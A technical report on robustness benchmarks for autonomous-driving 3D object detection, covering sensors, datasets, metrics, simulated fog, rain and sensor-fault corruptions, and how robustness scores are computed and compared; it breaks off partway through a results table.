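# Robustness benchmarks for autonomous-driving perception and what they must control for

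## What driving perception does and what a robustness benchmark tests

The perception stack of an automated vehicle is the software that turns data from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar into a list of nearby objects, each with a class, a position and a size. Developers mostly measure its accuracy on recordings from working sensors in fair weather. A robustness benchmark repeats the measurement on data degraded by problems such as real fog, simulated noise, a camera that has slipped on its mount or a lidar that has stopped sending, to show how much of that accuracy remains.

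### From one image and one scan to a list of boxes

The car used to record the public dataset nuScenes is one example (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Its six cameras each take a 1600 by 900 pixel colour image twelve times a second. A lidar sweeps 32 laser beams round the car twenty times a second and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, with a range of about 70 metres and an accuracy of 2 centimetres. Each reflection becomes one point with three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the return. A trigger fires each camera as the lidar passes the centre of its view, so the image and scan show nearly the same instant.

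The software then usually transforms both signals into one coordinate system, matches them by timestamp and fuses them (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*). Neural networks process the data, and *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) groups them by design. One network extracts features from the pixels. Another extracts features from the lidar points, often after sorting them into small cubes (voxels) or upright columns (pillars), because a raw point cloud is sparse and unordered. Some models project both sets of features onto a single overhead map, called the bird's-eye view (BEV). The last stage outputs a box for each likely object, with a class and a confidence score.

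*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, in which each box consists of seven numbers: three for the centre, and one each for length, width, height and heading angle. The nuScenes task also requires a velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

In the modular design that these benchmarks assume, the planning software works from the list, not the pixels. It predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds and picks a path and speed that avoid them all, so an error in the list directly affects the driving. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish errors of state, existence and classification. A state error is a wrong number in a box. For example, if an oncoming car's listed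 speed is too low, the planner will treat a gap as longer than it is. In an existence error, a real object such as a pedestrian has no box, or a box has no object and the car brakes for nothing. A classification error might label a pedestrian as a cyclist, causing the planner to mispredict where that person will be two seconds later.

### Cameras, lidar, radar and the models that combine them

A camera records edges and colour, which help software tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but the software has to infer distance from a flat image. Lidar measures distance directly but records little else. Its points thin out quickly with distance, and its range typically ends between 50 and 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures an object's speed from the Doppler shift, but its returns are sparser than lidar's and locate an object less precisely.

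The sensors also fail differently. Darkness removes most of the light a camera needs but hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own. Fog hides objects in the camera image. It also weakens the lidar returns from real objects and adds false ones, because the droplets scatter light back to the sensor. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, attribute changes in lidar performance in fog, snow and rain to scattering and occlusion. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, used camera, lidar and radar to record a test vehicle under adjustable, repeatable rain and fog, by day and by night. They say that all three sensors, including radar, can lose performance.

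Detection models can be camera-only, lidar-only or fusion models, which usually combine camera and lidar. The fusion method affects what happens when one sensor malfunctions. Gao and colleagues describe late fusion, where two complete detectors run side by side and the system merges their outputs. If the camera fails, the system can still use the lidar's boxes. In deep fusion, the two networks exchange features midway, so bad features from one branch can reach the other. Weak fusion uses one sensor to guide the processing of the other's data. A typical version takes a 2D box from the image and searches only the matching wedge of the point cloud, so it does no lidar search for an object the camera misses. Every kind of fusion also depends on the alignment between sensors, a weakness that a single-sensor model cannot have. Gao and colleagues found that small calibration or timing errors were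 enough to make fusion systems fail.

### The clean datasets and how they score a detector

Most robustness benchmarks start from one of three public datasets.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Sensors | Size | When a 3D detection counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | 7,481 training and 7,518 test frames | Overlap of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists |
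| nuScenes (2019) | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Centre within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres |
| Waymo Open (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | Overlap of 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists |

KITTI's "clean" data has no night or rain, but in nuScenes 19.4% of the annotated frames show rain and 11.6% show night. A model's clean accuracy on nuScenes therefore already includes some bad weather, and a benchmark that adds synthetic fog to every frame will add it to wet ones too. Researchers usually report results on the nuScenes validation split, which holds 150 scenes, 6,019 annotated frames and roughly 122,000 objects in range, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). This is small by current standards; *STELLAR* (2026), a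 study of how 3D detection improves with scale, used more than 50 million driving examples and models of up to 500 million parameters.

The standard score, average precision (AP), needs a rule for when a predicted box is correct. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* and Waymo's *3d detection* rules both use overlap, which is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the volume they cover together. nuScenes uses the distance between the two centres on the ground. If a predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 0.6 metres too far forward, the overlap for a car 4 metres long is 3.4 / 4.6 = 0.74, which passes. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres deep, the overlap is zero. nuScenes applies four distance limits, and both boxes fail the 0.5-metre limit and pass the other three.

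The benchmark then ranks the detections by confidence and computes precision and recall at each point down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Suppose a scene holds four cars and the detector puts out five boxes, in order right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1.0 up to a recall of one half and 0.75 at a recall of three quarters. The detector never finds the fourth car, so the last quarter of the recall range adds nothing. The AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If fog then makes the detector miss the third car it had found, AP falls to 0.50, a relative drop of 27%. A robustness score is essentially an average of such results over many corruptions and strengths.

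Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes, and nuScenes also averages over its four distance limits. KITTI's organisers sampled the precision-recall curve at 11 recall levels until October 2019 and have used 40 since then, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. Waymo's primary metric weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading, because plain AP gives full credit for detecting a car even if the predicted heading points the wrong way.

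The nuScenes detection score, NDS, also rewards a detector for measuring objects well once it has found them:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors for the matched boxes: position in metres, size, orientation in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar-only model, with MonoDIS, a camera-only one, and found nearly equal mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. The errors of PointPillars were 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Subtracting each from 1 and adding the results gives 3.00, so its NDS is (1.525 + 3.00) / 10, or 45.3%. MonoDIS scored 38.4%, largely because its velocity error was 1.55 metres per second. The formula caps every error at 1, so velocity added nothing to its score. The cap is a problem for robustness work because once a model's velocity error passes 1 metre per second, a heavier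 corruption can make that error much worse without changing the score.

PointPillars and MonoDIS had nearly the same mAP but opposite strengths. PointPillars had 68.4% AP on cars against 47.8% for MonoDIS, but 1.1% on bicycles against 24.5%. Thin bicycle frames return few laser points, but the sensor does not explain the whole gap, because MonoDIS was also trained with rare classes oversampled. The matching rule also affected the results on bicycles, where MonoDIS moved ahead of both lidar models when Caesar and colleagues switched from overlap to centre distance.

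### Bad weather, broken sensors, strange objects and attacks

"Robustness" covers at least four different problems. The first is a difficult environment, such as fog, snow, low sun or night, where the equipment works as built but the surroundings make perception harder. The second is a fault in the sensor, its mounting, its clock or its data link, which can occur even in clear weather. The third is an unfamiliar object, such as an overturned trailer, which the model may miss even when the data is flawless because the training set contained nothing like it. The fourth is a deliberate attack, in which someone crafts a change to mislead the model.

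Robustness to attacks is defined differently from robustness to corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the probability that the model *f* still gives the right answer *y* on a corrupted input, P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*), averaged over corruptions *c* and ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*) over all changes δ below some small size. A model can have a high average and a very low minimum. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied eight image and three radar perturbations to five fusion designs and found that fusion alone does not confer adversarial robustness.

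The rest of this report covers difficult environments and sensor faults. A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of road, weather, light, speed and traffic conditions for which its maker designed it. A manufacturer can exclude a difficult environment such as heavy snow from the ODD, but it can't exclude sensor faults in the same way, because a connector can work loose even in clear weather.

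Some studies test sensor failures separately from weather and lighting. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) takes lidar blackouts, missing beams and dead camera views from one test set, nuScenes-R, and fog, snow, sunlight, rain and night from another, nuScenes-C. Often the distinction is less clear. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, classify motion blur as a sensor malfunction, while Dong and colleagues attribute it to driving too fast. Dong and colleagues also use the same image noise to represent both low light and a defective camera. Eight of their 27 corruptions alter the objects themselves, for instance by stretching or shearing them, which is closer to the unfamiliar-object problem. Because corrupted data reproduce a symptom without identifying its cause, an average over all 27 mixes problems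 that call for different remedies.

### Why a high rank is not yet quality assurance

Quality assurance means producing evidence that a system meets stated requirements. A requirement for perception might be that the stack detects a pedestrian 50 metres ahead in at least 99.9% of frames in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a requirement that a system either meets or does not.

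Hoss and colleagues divide any test into a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference (knowledge of the true answer). Public benchmarks provide the last three, but their criterion is usually just that a new algorithm should rank above the old ones. The people who record the data seek varied road users more than dangerous situations, and the benchmarks mostly do not examine the sensor hardware. Safety standards do not fill these gaps, because they mostly leave the design of perception tests to the manufacturer.

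Leaderboard rank can be weak evidence of which perception system is better. On KITTI's leaderboard for finding cars in images, the hundredth entry scores only about three points below the first (94.77% against 98.06% at moderate difficulty), and the data includes no rainy or night-time drives. Rank also depends on the metric. Hoss and colleagues report an analysis of nuScenes entries in which the order changed significantly once the metric measured how far detection errors alter a motion planner's output.

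Gao and colleagues call building a benchmark a common way to enable quality assurance, which seems right because shared data and a shared metric let outsiders check a claim. But someone still has to state the requirement and show that the test conditions match it.

### From ImageNet-C to corrupted lidar scans

The method of deliberately corrupting clean data came to driving from image classification. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, from noise and blur to snow and fog, at five severity levels to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and released the result as ImageNet-C. The same year Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the method to 2D detection in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. Their datasets included Cityscapes-C, a set of street scenes on which the AP of a standard detector fell from 36.4% to 12.2%.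 For lidar, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) covers 25 corruption types, and *Robo3D* (2023) covers eight, including wet ground and crosstalk between scanners. Dong and colleagues then corrupted camera and lidar data together to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) did similar work on nuScenes specifically for fusion models. These sets are still used. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports car AP on KITTI-C and mAP over all classes on nuScenes-C. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), however, treats published robustness results only as context, because they were produced with different corruption recipes, severity levels, trained models and scoring code.

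## How corrupted test data are made from clean recordings

Most robustness benchmarks are made by using software to corrupt recordings that are already labelled. Dong and colleagues see two problems with using recordings of real fog or snow instead. Bad-weather datasets are small, because the weather is rare and collecting the data is expensive. They also come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so a drop in accuracy could come from the fog or from the unfamiliar city. Corrupting a clean recording keeps the street, the traffic and the sensors the same, so any difference between the clean and corrupted scores comes from the corruption. Real fog may still affect a model differently from simulated fog.

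### Twenty-seven corruptions at five strengths

Dong and colleagues built KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C from the validation splits of the original datasets. KITTI's has 3,769 frames. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* instead used all 7,481 labelled KITTI frames and applied 25 corruptions at six severity levels, producing 1,122,150 examples. The labelled frames include the 3,712 that models usually train on, so anyone who uses the set has to keep those frames separate from the test data.

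The 27 corruptions fall into five groups. Each has five severity levels, which makes 135 damaged versions of a frame.

| Group | Corruptions | An example, from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (4) | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight | Sunlight adds random errors of about 2 metres to 1% to 5% of lidar points, and a sun of 30 to 70 pixels to the image |
| Sensor (10) | Lidar: density decrease, cutout, crosstalk, lost field of view, and Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise. Camera: the same three kinds of noise | Crosstalk, which is interference from other lidars, adds errors of about 3 metres to 0.4% to 2% of points |
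| Motion (3) | Motion compensation, moving object, motion blur | Motion blur applies a zoom factor of 2 to 6 to the image |
| Object (8) | Density decrease, cutout and three kinds of noise inside an object's box; shear, scale, rotation | Scaling changes an object's dimensions by 4% to 20% |
| Alignment (2) | Spatial and temporal misalignment | One sensor's data stays stuck for 2 to 10 frames |

KITTI-C includes only 24 of the 27 corruptions. It omits the lost field of view because KITTI labels only the objects in front of the car and most models already use just the front 90 degrees of the scan, so this corruption would be of little use as a test. It also omits motion compensation (correcting a scan for the car's own movement during the sweep) and temporal misalignment, which need position and timestamp data that the KITTI frames lack. With 24 corruptions at five levels, KITTI-C still has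 about 452,000 frames.

Some corruptions affect only the camera or only the lidar, and others affect both. When the software shears or rotates a car, it applies the same transformation to the lidar points and to the corners of the car's bounding box. It then projects the corners into the image and warps the pixels to fit, so the camera and lidar data show the same deformed car. Weather effects are matched much more loosely between the two sensors.

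### What simulated fog does to a laser pulse

Dong and colleagues, *Robo3D* and *MultiCorrupt* all simulate lidar fog with a method from Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*. A lidar sends out a pulse and measures the power that returns as a function of distance. In clear air there is one peak, from the solid object. In fog that peak shrinks, and the droplets in front of the object add a second, broader one:

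P_fog(R) = exp(−2αR₀) × P_clear(R) + P_soft(R)

R₀ is the distance to the object and α is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. The factor of 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. P_soft is the echo from the droplets, which grows with the backscatter coefficient β. P_soft has no closed formula, so the program computes it numerically in steps of 10 centimetres and finds its peak.

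For each point in the scan, the program then compares the two echoes. If the object's weakened echo is at least as strong as the fog's, the point keeps its position and only loses intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point along the beam to the distance of the fog's peak, multiplied by a random factor between one half and two. Without that factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the car.

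The five fog levels in KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C use attenuation coefficients (α) of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre. Hahner and colleagues equate these with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. For a lidar point with an intensity of 100 on a parked car 30 metres ahead, level 4 fog reduces the car's echo to 100 × exp(−2 × 0.03 × 30) = 16.5. If the fog's own echo peaks 4 metres away with a strength of 10, the point stays on the car at intensity 16.5. If that peak is 20 instead, it exceeds the car's echo, and the program moves the point to somewhere between 2 and 8 metres from the sensor, so the parked car loses a point and a false one appears near the sensor.

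At 30 metres, the five fog levels leave 74%, 55%, 30%, 17% and 3% of the object's signal. Doubling the distance has the same effect as doubling α, so level 4 fog also leaves 3% of the signal from a car 60 metres away. Because the signal loss depends on distance, the method is better than scattering random noise over the scan. It also reproduces a pattern Hahner and colleagues observed in real fog, where false points appear mostly in directions with open space and rarely in front of a nearby wall or hill.

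The method makes simplifications that matter for a benchmark. It assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that every surface has the same reflectivity, a constant that Hahner and colleagues tuned until the intensities resembled those in real foggy scans. Both echoes in the program are proportional to the point's original intensity, so it cancels out when they are compared. A bright road sign and a black car at the same distance therefore turn into fog points at the same fog density, although the sign's stronger echo should remain detectable in denser fog.

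The constants are also specific to one sensor, the 64-beam lidar that recorded both KITTI and the foggy test data. The nuScenes and Waymo cars use different lidars. With the same five values of α, fog reduced the accuracy of the lidar-only model PointPillars by 12% on nuScenes-C and by more than 98% on Waymo-C. Visibility is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference, and "level 3 fog" evidently does not mean the same condition in all three datasets.

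Visibility alone does not fully determine how fog affects even a single sensor. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates attenuation and backscatter from droplet sizes. In moderate fog, detection results were comparable to those from simulations based on visibility alone. In dense advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, car detection fell by about 10%, and the paper recommends the full calculation for such fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compares methods for simulating fog, including neural networks that learn the effect from examples, and finds no established standard for lidar. It rates physical models as the easiest to interpret and control.

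### Rain, noise and missing points

For lidar rain, Dong and colleagues use the simulator from *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021). Its main input is the rain rate, and the five levels are 0.20, 0.73, 1.5625, 3.125 and 7.29 millimetres an hour, from drizzle to fairly heavy rain. For each lidar point, the program places random large drops along the beam, more of them at higher rain rates, and calculates the power reflected by the object and by the drop with the strongest return. If both are below the lidar's detection limit, the point disappears. If the drop reflects more than the object, the point moves to the drop. Otherwise the point stays roughly in place, with lower reflectivity and a random range error that grows as the signal weakens.

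Rain absorbs surprisingly little of the light. Kilic and colleagues give an approximate formula that predicts measured attenuation to within 25%:

attenuation in decibels per kilometre = 1.45 × (rain rate)^0.64

In simulated rain of 7.29 millimetres an hour, the signal loses 5.2 decibels per kilometre. The round trip to a car 50 metres away is 100 metres, so the loss is half a decibel, or 11% of the signal. Level 5 fog removes about 260 decibels per kilometre, fifty times as much. Most of the damage in simulated rain must therefore come from the individual drops.

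The noise and density corruptions are simpler. Gaussian noise moves every lidar point by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres at level 1 and 10 centimetres at level 5. The level 1 error is about as large as the nuScenes lidar's own error. Density decrease deletes 6%, 12%, 18%, 24% or 30% of the points at random. Cutout deletes two to ten clumps, each containing 2% of all points, for a total of 4% to 20%. It deletes fewer points than density decrease, but a single clump can include every point on a pedestrian.

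### What a severity level measures

An engineer can compare a benchmark's fog with the limits in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) if the benchmark states visibility in metres, but not if it gives only a severity label such as "level 3". *MultiCorrupt* gives physical units for fog and snow, and *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for combined camera and lidar faults, uses the same values.

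*Robo3D* uses the fog method of Hahner and colleagues but sets its levels differently. Its three levels fix the backscatter coefficient β at 0.008, 0.05 and 0.2, while the program picks the attenuation coefficient α at random from a list that runs from 0 to 0.06. A "heavy" fog scan can therefore have many false returns and no attenuation. Hahner and colleagues tie the two coefficients together by setting β to 0.046 divided by the visibility, which gives 0.00092 at 50 metres, the densest fog in KITTI-C. Taken at face value, even the light level in *Robo3D* has almost nine times that backscatter, so nobody can convert its levels into a visibility.

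Several *Robo3D* settings also change with the dataset. Crosstalk affects 0.6% to 1% of the points on KITTI and Waymo but 3% to 12% on nuScenes. The random error that simulates motion blur is at most 10 centimetres on KITTI and 40 on nuScenes. The different lidars may justify these changes, but a model's "heavy" scores on two datasets still reflect different conditions.

Documentation can also misdescribe a corruption's settings. For missing beams on KITTI, *Robo3D* lists 48, 32 and 16, from light to heavy, and describes them as the number of beams to drop. Read literally, this would make the light level the harshest, so the numbers are almost certainly the beams that remain. For a related corruption on the 32-beam nuScenes lidar, *Robo3D* lists 24, 16 and 12, while Liu and colleagues drop 8, 16 and 20 beams, which leaves those same numbers.

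*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) contains ten video clips from a forward-facing action camera in a car in Michigan, each 128 frames or about 4.3 seconds long, and 600 corrupted copies. It sets the strength of all 12 corruptions with the same five numbers, 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, rather than in physical units, and nothing suggests that 0.35 of fog is as serious as 0.35 of JPEG compression. Aher stores the generation parameters with each clip, such as the angle of the rain streaks or the shift in exposure, so users can regenerate any clip exactly. Each clip also has a "sensor health" score, which Aher computes from the severity value and a weight for each type of corruption. Aher presents the score's steady fall with severity as a sign that it works, but the formula makes that fall almost inevitable.

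| Benchmark | Base recordings | Corruptions | Fog, light to heavy | Heaviest rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | 27 (24 on KITTI), 5 levels | Lidar: 600 to 50 m visibility. Camera: image-library levels 1 to 5 | Lidar: 7.29 mm/h for both. Camera: image-library settings |
| Gao and colleagues | KITTI | 13, mostly 3 levels | 104 to 51 m for both sensors | Rain, 50 mm/h for both sensors |
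| *Robo3D* | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | 8, lidar only, 3 levels | Backscatter coefficient 0.008 to 0.2 | Snowfall rate 2.5, no unit given |
| *MultiCorrupt* | nuScenes | 10, 3 levels | 300 to 50 m for both sensors | Snow, 70 mm/h for both sensors |
| Liu and colleagues | nuScenes | 16, including 6 pairs, 3 levels | 300 to 50 m for both sensors | Snow, 70 mm/h for both sensors |
| Aher | 10 new video clips | 12, camera only, 5 levels | 0.08 to 0.75, no unit | 0.75, no unit |

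For some corruptions, the benchmarks' severity scales hardly overlap. The lightest rain in Gao and colleagues, at 10 millimetres an hour, is heavier than the heaviest in Dong and colleagues. The lightest point-dropping level in *MultiCorrupt* deletes 70% of the scan, more than twice the maximum in nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues, Gao and colleagues and *Robo3D* also each call their own corrupted version of KITTI "KITTI-C", so a paper that reports a score on KITTI-C must specify which version it used.

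### One storm for both sensors

A fusion model needs camera and lidar data that show the same weather. Dong and colleagues set the rain level for lidar as a rate in millimetres an hour and for the camera as a density setting in an image library, from 0.01 to 0.20, without matching the two. At every level, the software also puts a grey layer of 30% opacity over the image and darkens it by 30%. At level 1, the lidar data show a drizzle of 0.2 millimetres an hour that barely weakens the signal, while the image is already grey and noticeably darker.

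This affects comparisons between types of model. In nuScenes-C's simulated rain, the lidar-only PointPillars lost no accuracy, while the camera-only BEVFormer lost 40%. Rain may well affect cameras more, but part of the gap could come from the particular settings chosen for each sensor, and we can't tell how much from the scores.

Fog has the same problem. The lidar fog is simulated for a given visibility, and its effect grows with distance. The camera fog combines a software library's fog effect, at levels 1 to 5, with a grey layer of 10% to 50% opacity. This layer covers a nearby pedestrian and a distant lorry equally, whereas real fog would obscure the lorry more.

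Gao and colleagues set the lidar and camera simulators to the same physical conditions: rain of 10, 25 or 50 millimetres an hour, and fog with visibility of 104, 80 or 51 metres. *MultiCorrupt* takes a similar approach, as do Liu and colleagues. Both convert the lidar fog parameters into parameters for an image fog model, and both use a single snowfall rate to corrupt the data from the two sensors.

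Matching the inputs removes an arbitrary choice and lets others check the two simulators against recordings of the same rain. The simulated data may still not match, because each sensor's simulator has its own errors. For example, a rain model that degrades images too little will still do so when the rate is set to 25 millimetres an hour.

Matching by level number is much weaker. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies snow, fog and motion blur to camera and lidar data simultaneously at "the same severity level", but it takes its lidar corruptions from *Robo3D* and its camera corruptions from RoboBEV, a separate benchmark for camera models. The second fog level in *Robo3D* is a backscatter coefficient of 0.05, and the second level of image fog in another benchmark may not represent equally dense fog.

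### Labels that no longer fit the data

A corrupted copy keeps the labels of the clean recording, so its score is fair only if those labels still describe what a good detector should find. Dong and colleagues therefore adjusted the severity of each corruption so that people could still detect the objects. Cutout and lost field of view are exceptions because they can delete every lidar point on an object, and the benchmark still counts it as a miss when the detector doesn't find that object.

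The five levels of field-of-view loss keep 210, 180, 150, 120 and 90 degrees of the lidar's full circle. If objects were spread evenly around the car, a perfect lidar-only detector could find 58%, 50%, 42%, 33% and 25% of them, or 42% on average. Objects aren't spread evenly, so the real limits differ, but a low score here mostly reflects how much of the scene the corruption removed.

Dong and colleagues told a reviewer they would discard objects that had become invisible, but decided against it because a fusion model can still find those objects in the camera images. If each type of model had its own list of valid objects, the results would be hard to compare. Keeping the objects is reasonable when evaluating the whole vehicle, since its planner must still account for a pedestrian in the lidar's blind arc, but it is a poor choice when comparing how well two lidar-only detectors cope with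 partial data. A benchmark could serve both purposes by publishing a second score for the objects that remain visible to at least one of a model's sensors.

*Robo3D* makes a similar decision about "incomplete echo", its name for the missing returns from dark vehicles. The program deletes 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles but leaves the boxes unchanged, because the real vehicles would still be there. It uses the labels to find those points, as do the local corruptions of Dong and colleagues. Using the labels this way is harmless in a test set, but a model trained on data made this way could learn that a box-shaped patch with unusually few points marks a car.

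False points raise the opposite problem, because they have no label in the original data. For segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every point, *Robo3D* excludes the points that fog, snow and crosstalk create from scoring. A segmentation model that mistakes a bank of fog for a lorry is therefore not penalized for those points. A detection model that made the same mistake would lose accuracy, because a box around the fog counts as a false detection.

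Corruptions that reshape an object need new labels. If the software enlarges a car by 20% in all three dimensions but leaves the label unchanged, a perfect box around the enlarged car has 1.2³ = 1.73 times the label's volume, and their overlap (intersection over union) is 1 / 1.73 = 0.58. KITTI's threshold for a car is 0.7, so the perfect box counts as an error. Scaling the label by the same factors fixes this. A sheared car is harder to label because its outline is no longer a rectangular box, which is the only shape the label can describe.

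### Faults that last and faults that coincide

Real faults usually persist, but many benchmarks corrupt each frame separately. A camera that has lost its connection stays dark until someone repairs it, and fog does not clear for half a second and then return. In *MultiCorrupt*, the missing-camera corruption drops frames independently, with a probability of 0.4 for each camera and timestamp at level 2. The annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so a two-second outage requires a camera to lose four frames in a row. Such outages are rare in the test, because the chance of losing any given four consecutive frames is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

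How long a camera drops out matters more for models that use earlier frames. BEVFormer combines current images with features from previous ones, so it may be able to bridge a gap of one frame, but it cannot make up for a camera that stopped sending a minute ago. Liu and colleagues separate the two cases with a "camera crash" corruption, which continuously removes two, four or five of the six views, and a "frame lost" corruption, which removes frames at random.

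Misalignment has the same problem. At the lightest level of *MultiCorrupt*, 20% of frames get a rotation error of 1 degree, and at the heaviest, 60% get an error of 3 degrees, but a camera that has slipped on its mount would be misaligned in every frame. Because the angle and the share of affected frames rise together, their effects on the score also can't be separated. *Robo3D* attributes its missing beams to dust and insects that stay on the lidar until somebody cleans it, but its formula picks the beams at random for a single scan and has no rule for carrying them over to the next.

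*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) fixes this in simulated driving tests by keeping severity constant throughout a route. Aher applies one severity setting to each continuous video clip, so users can also study how a model behaves as a problem continues, though only for about four seconds.

Every corrupted clip in *DRIVE-C* has exactly one corruption, although Aher points out that rain often comes with drops on the lens, and low light with motion blur. The scripts let users apply several corruptions, but the order matters because in a real camera, light passes through the rain and then the lens before the sensor adds noise and the image is compressed.

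Single-fault tests can be misleading, especially for fusion models, because the undamaged sensor compensates for the damaged one. Dong and colleagues added noise to camera and lidar data at the same time and found that the fusion model Focals Conv performed worse than lidar-only models. Liu and colleagues tested six pairings of a camera fault with a lidar fault. A camera crash and incomplete lidar echoes each reduced accuracy only slightly on their own, but substantially when combined.

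There are too many combinations of corruptions to test them all. The 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues form 351 pairs, and with five severity levels for each corruption, testing every pair would take 8,775 conditions, compared with 135 for single corruptions. Benchmark designers have to choose, and the best candidates are pairs with a common cause, such as snowfall and a snow-covered lens, or night and the motion blur from longer exposures. Most of the pairs in Liu and colleagues combine a camera failure with an unrelated lidar problem. These pairs are a hard test of fusion, but such failures should rarely coincide on the road unless both sensors share a power supply or a data link.

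## How robustness is scored and what the scores show

Testing one camera-lidar model on nuScenes-C produces 135 mAP values, one for each corruption at each severity level. It is hard to rank models using that many values, so benchmarks combine them into one or two scores. Different formulas for combining them can rank the same models in different orders.

### Averages, ratios and worst cases

Dong and colleagues start with a plain average. For each corruption c they average AP over the five severity levels s, and then they average over all N corruptions:

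AP_cor = (1/N) × Σ_c [(1/5) × Σ_s AP(c, s)]

This favours detectors that still find many objects in degraded data, whatever the reason, so a model with high clean accuracy has a head start. The relative drop, which they call relative corruption error, removes it:

relative drop = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

KITTI grades each labelled object as easy, moderate or hard, based on its size in the image and how much of it is hidden. For cars graded moderate in KITTI-C, the score of the lidar-only model SECOND falls from 81.59 to 70.45, a relative drop of 13.65%.

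Other benchmarks report the share of clean AP retained under corruption, AP_cor / AP_clean, which for SECOND is 86.35%. *MultiCorrupt* calls this resistance ability, while *Robo3D* and *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* call it resilience rate. The ratio is one minus the relative drop, and it depends heavily on the underlying metric. In nuScenes-C snow, the camera-only model BEVFormer retains 14% of its mAP and 30% of its NDS, because half of NDS measures the accuracy of the boxes that still match objects. *MultiCorrupt* uses NDS for its published ratios, which makes the degradation look milder than mAP ratios would.

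A third family compares each model with a fixed baseline model. *Robo3D* took its corruption error (CE) from ImageNet-C:

CE_c = Σ_s (1 − AP(c, s)) / Σ_s (1 − AP_baseline(c, s))

mCE is the mean, over all corruptions, of a model's error divided by a baseline's, and lower is better. Dividing by the baseline's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean, but it makes every result depend on the benchmark's choice of baseline. *Beyond One Shot, Beyond One Perspective* (2025), a paper on pretraining for lidar models, still uses mCE. *MultiCorrupt* has a variant that divides scores instead of errors. Under excess brightness, the fusion model DeepInteraction retains 96.9% of its NDS and the baseline BEVFusion retains 96.7%. But DeepInteraction starts from a lower clean score, so the comparison with the baseline puts it 3.15% behind.

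The last option is to report the worst case. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) takes the lowest mAP over all corruptions at a given severity. It tested 61 image detectors on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, and found a strong positive correlation between clean and worst-case mAP. Yet every detector's worst-case score at severity 3 was very low, because a few corruptions, including two kinds of motion blur and a depth-dependent fog, made the detectors fail almost completely. A worst-case score shows failures that an average would hide, but it also means that a single badly calibrated corruption can determine the whole ranking.

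The nuScenes-C results of Dong and colleagues show how much the choice matters. The drops in this table are computed from their mAP scores, and the worst case is the lowest score for any corruption after averaging over severities.

| Model | Sensors | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Relative drop | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.45 | 61.03 | 10.8% | 27.17, lost field of view |
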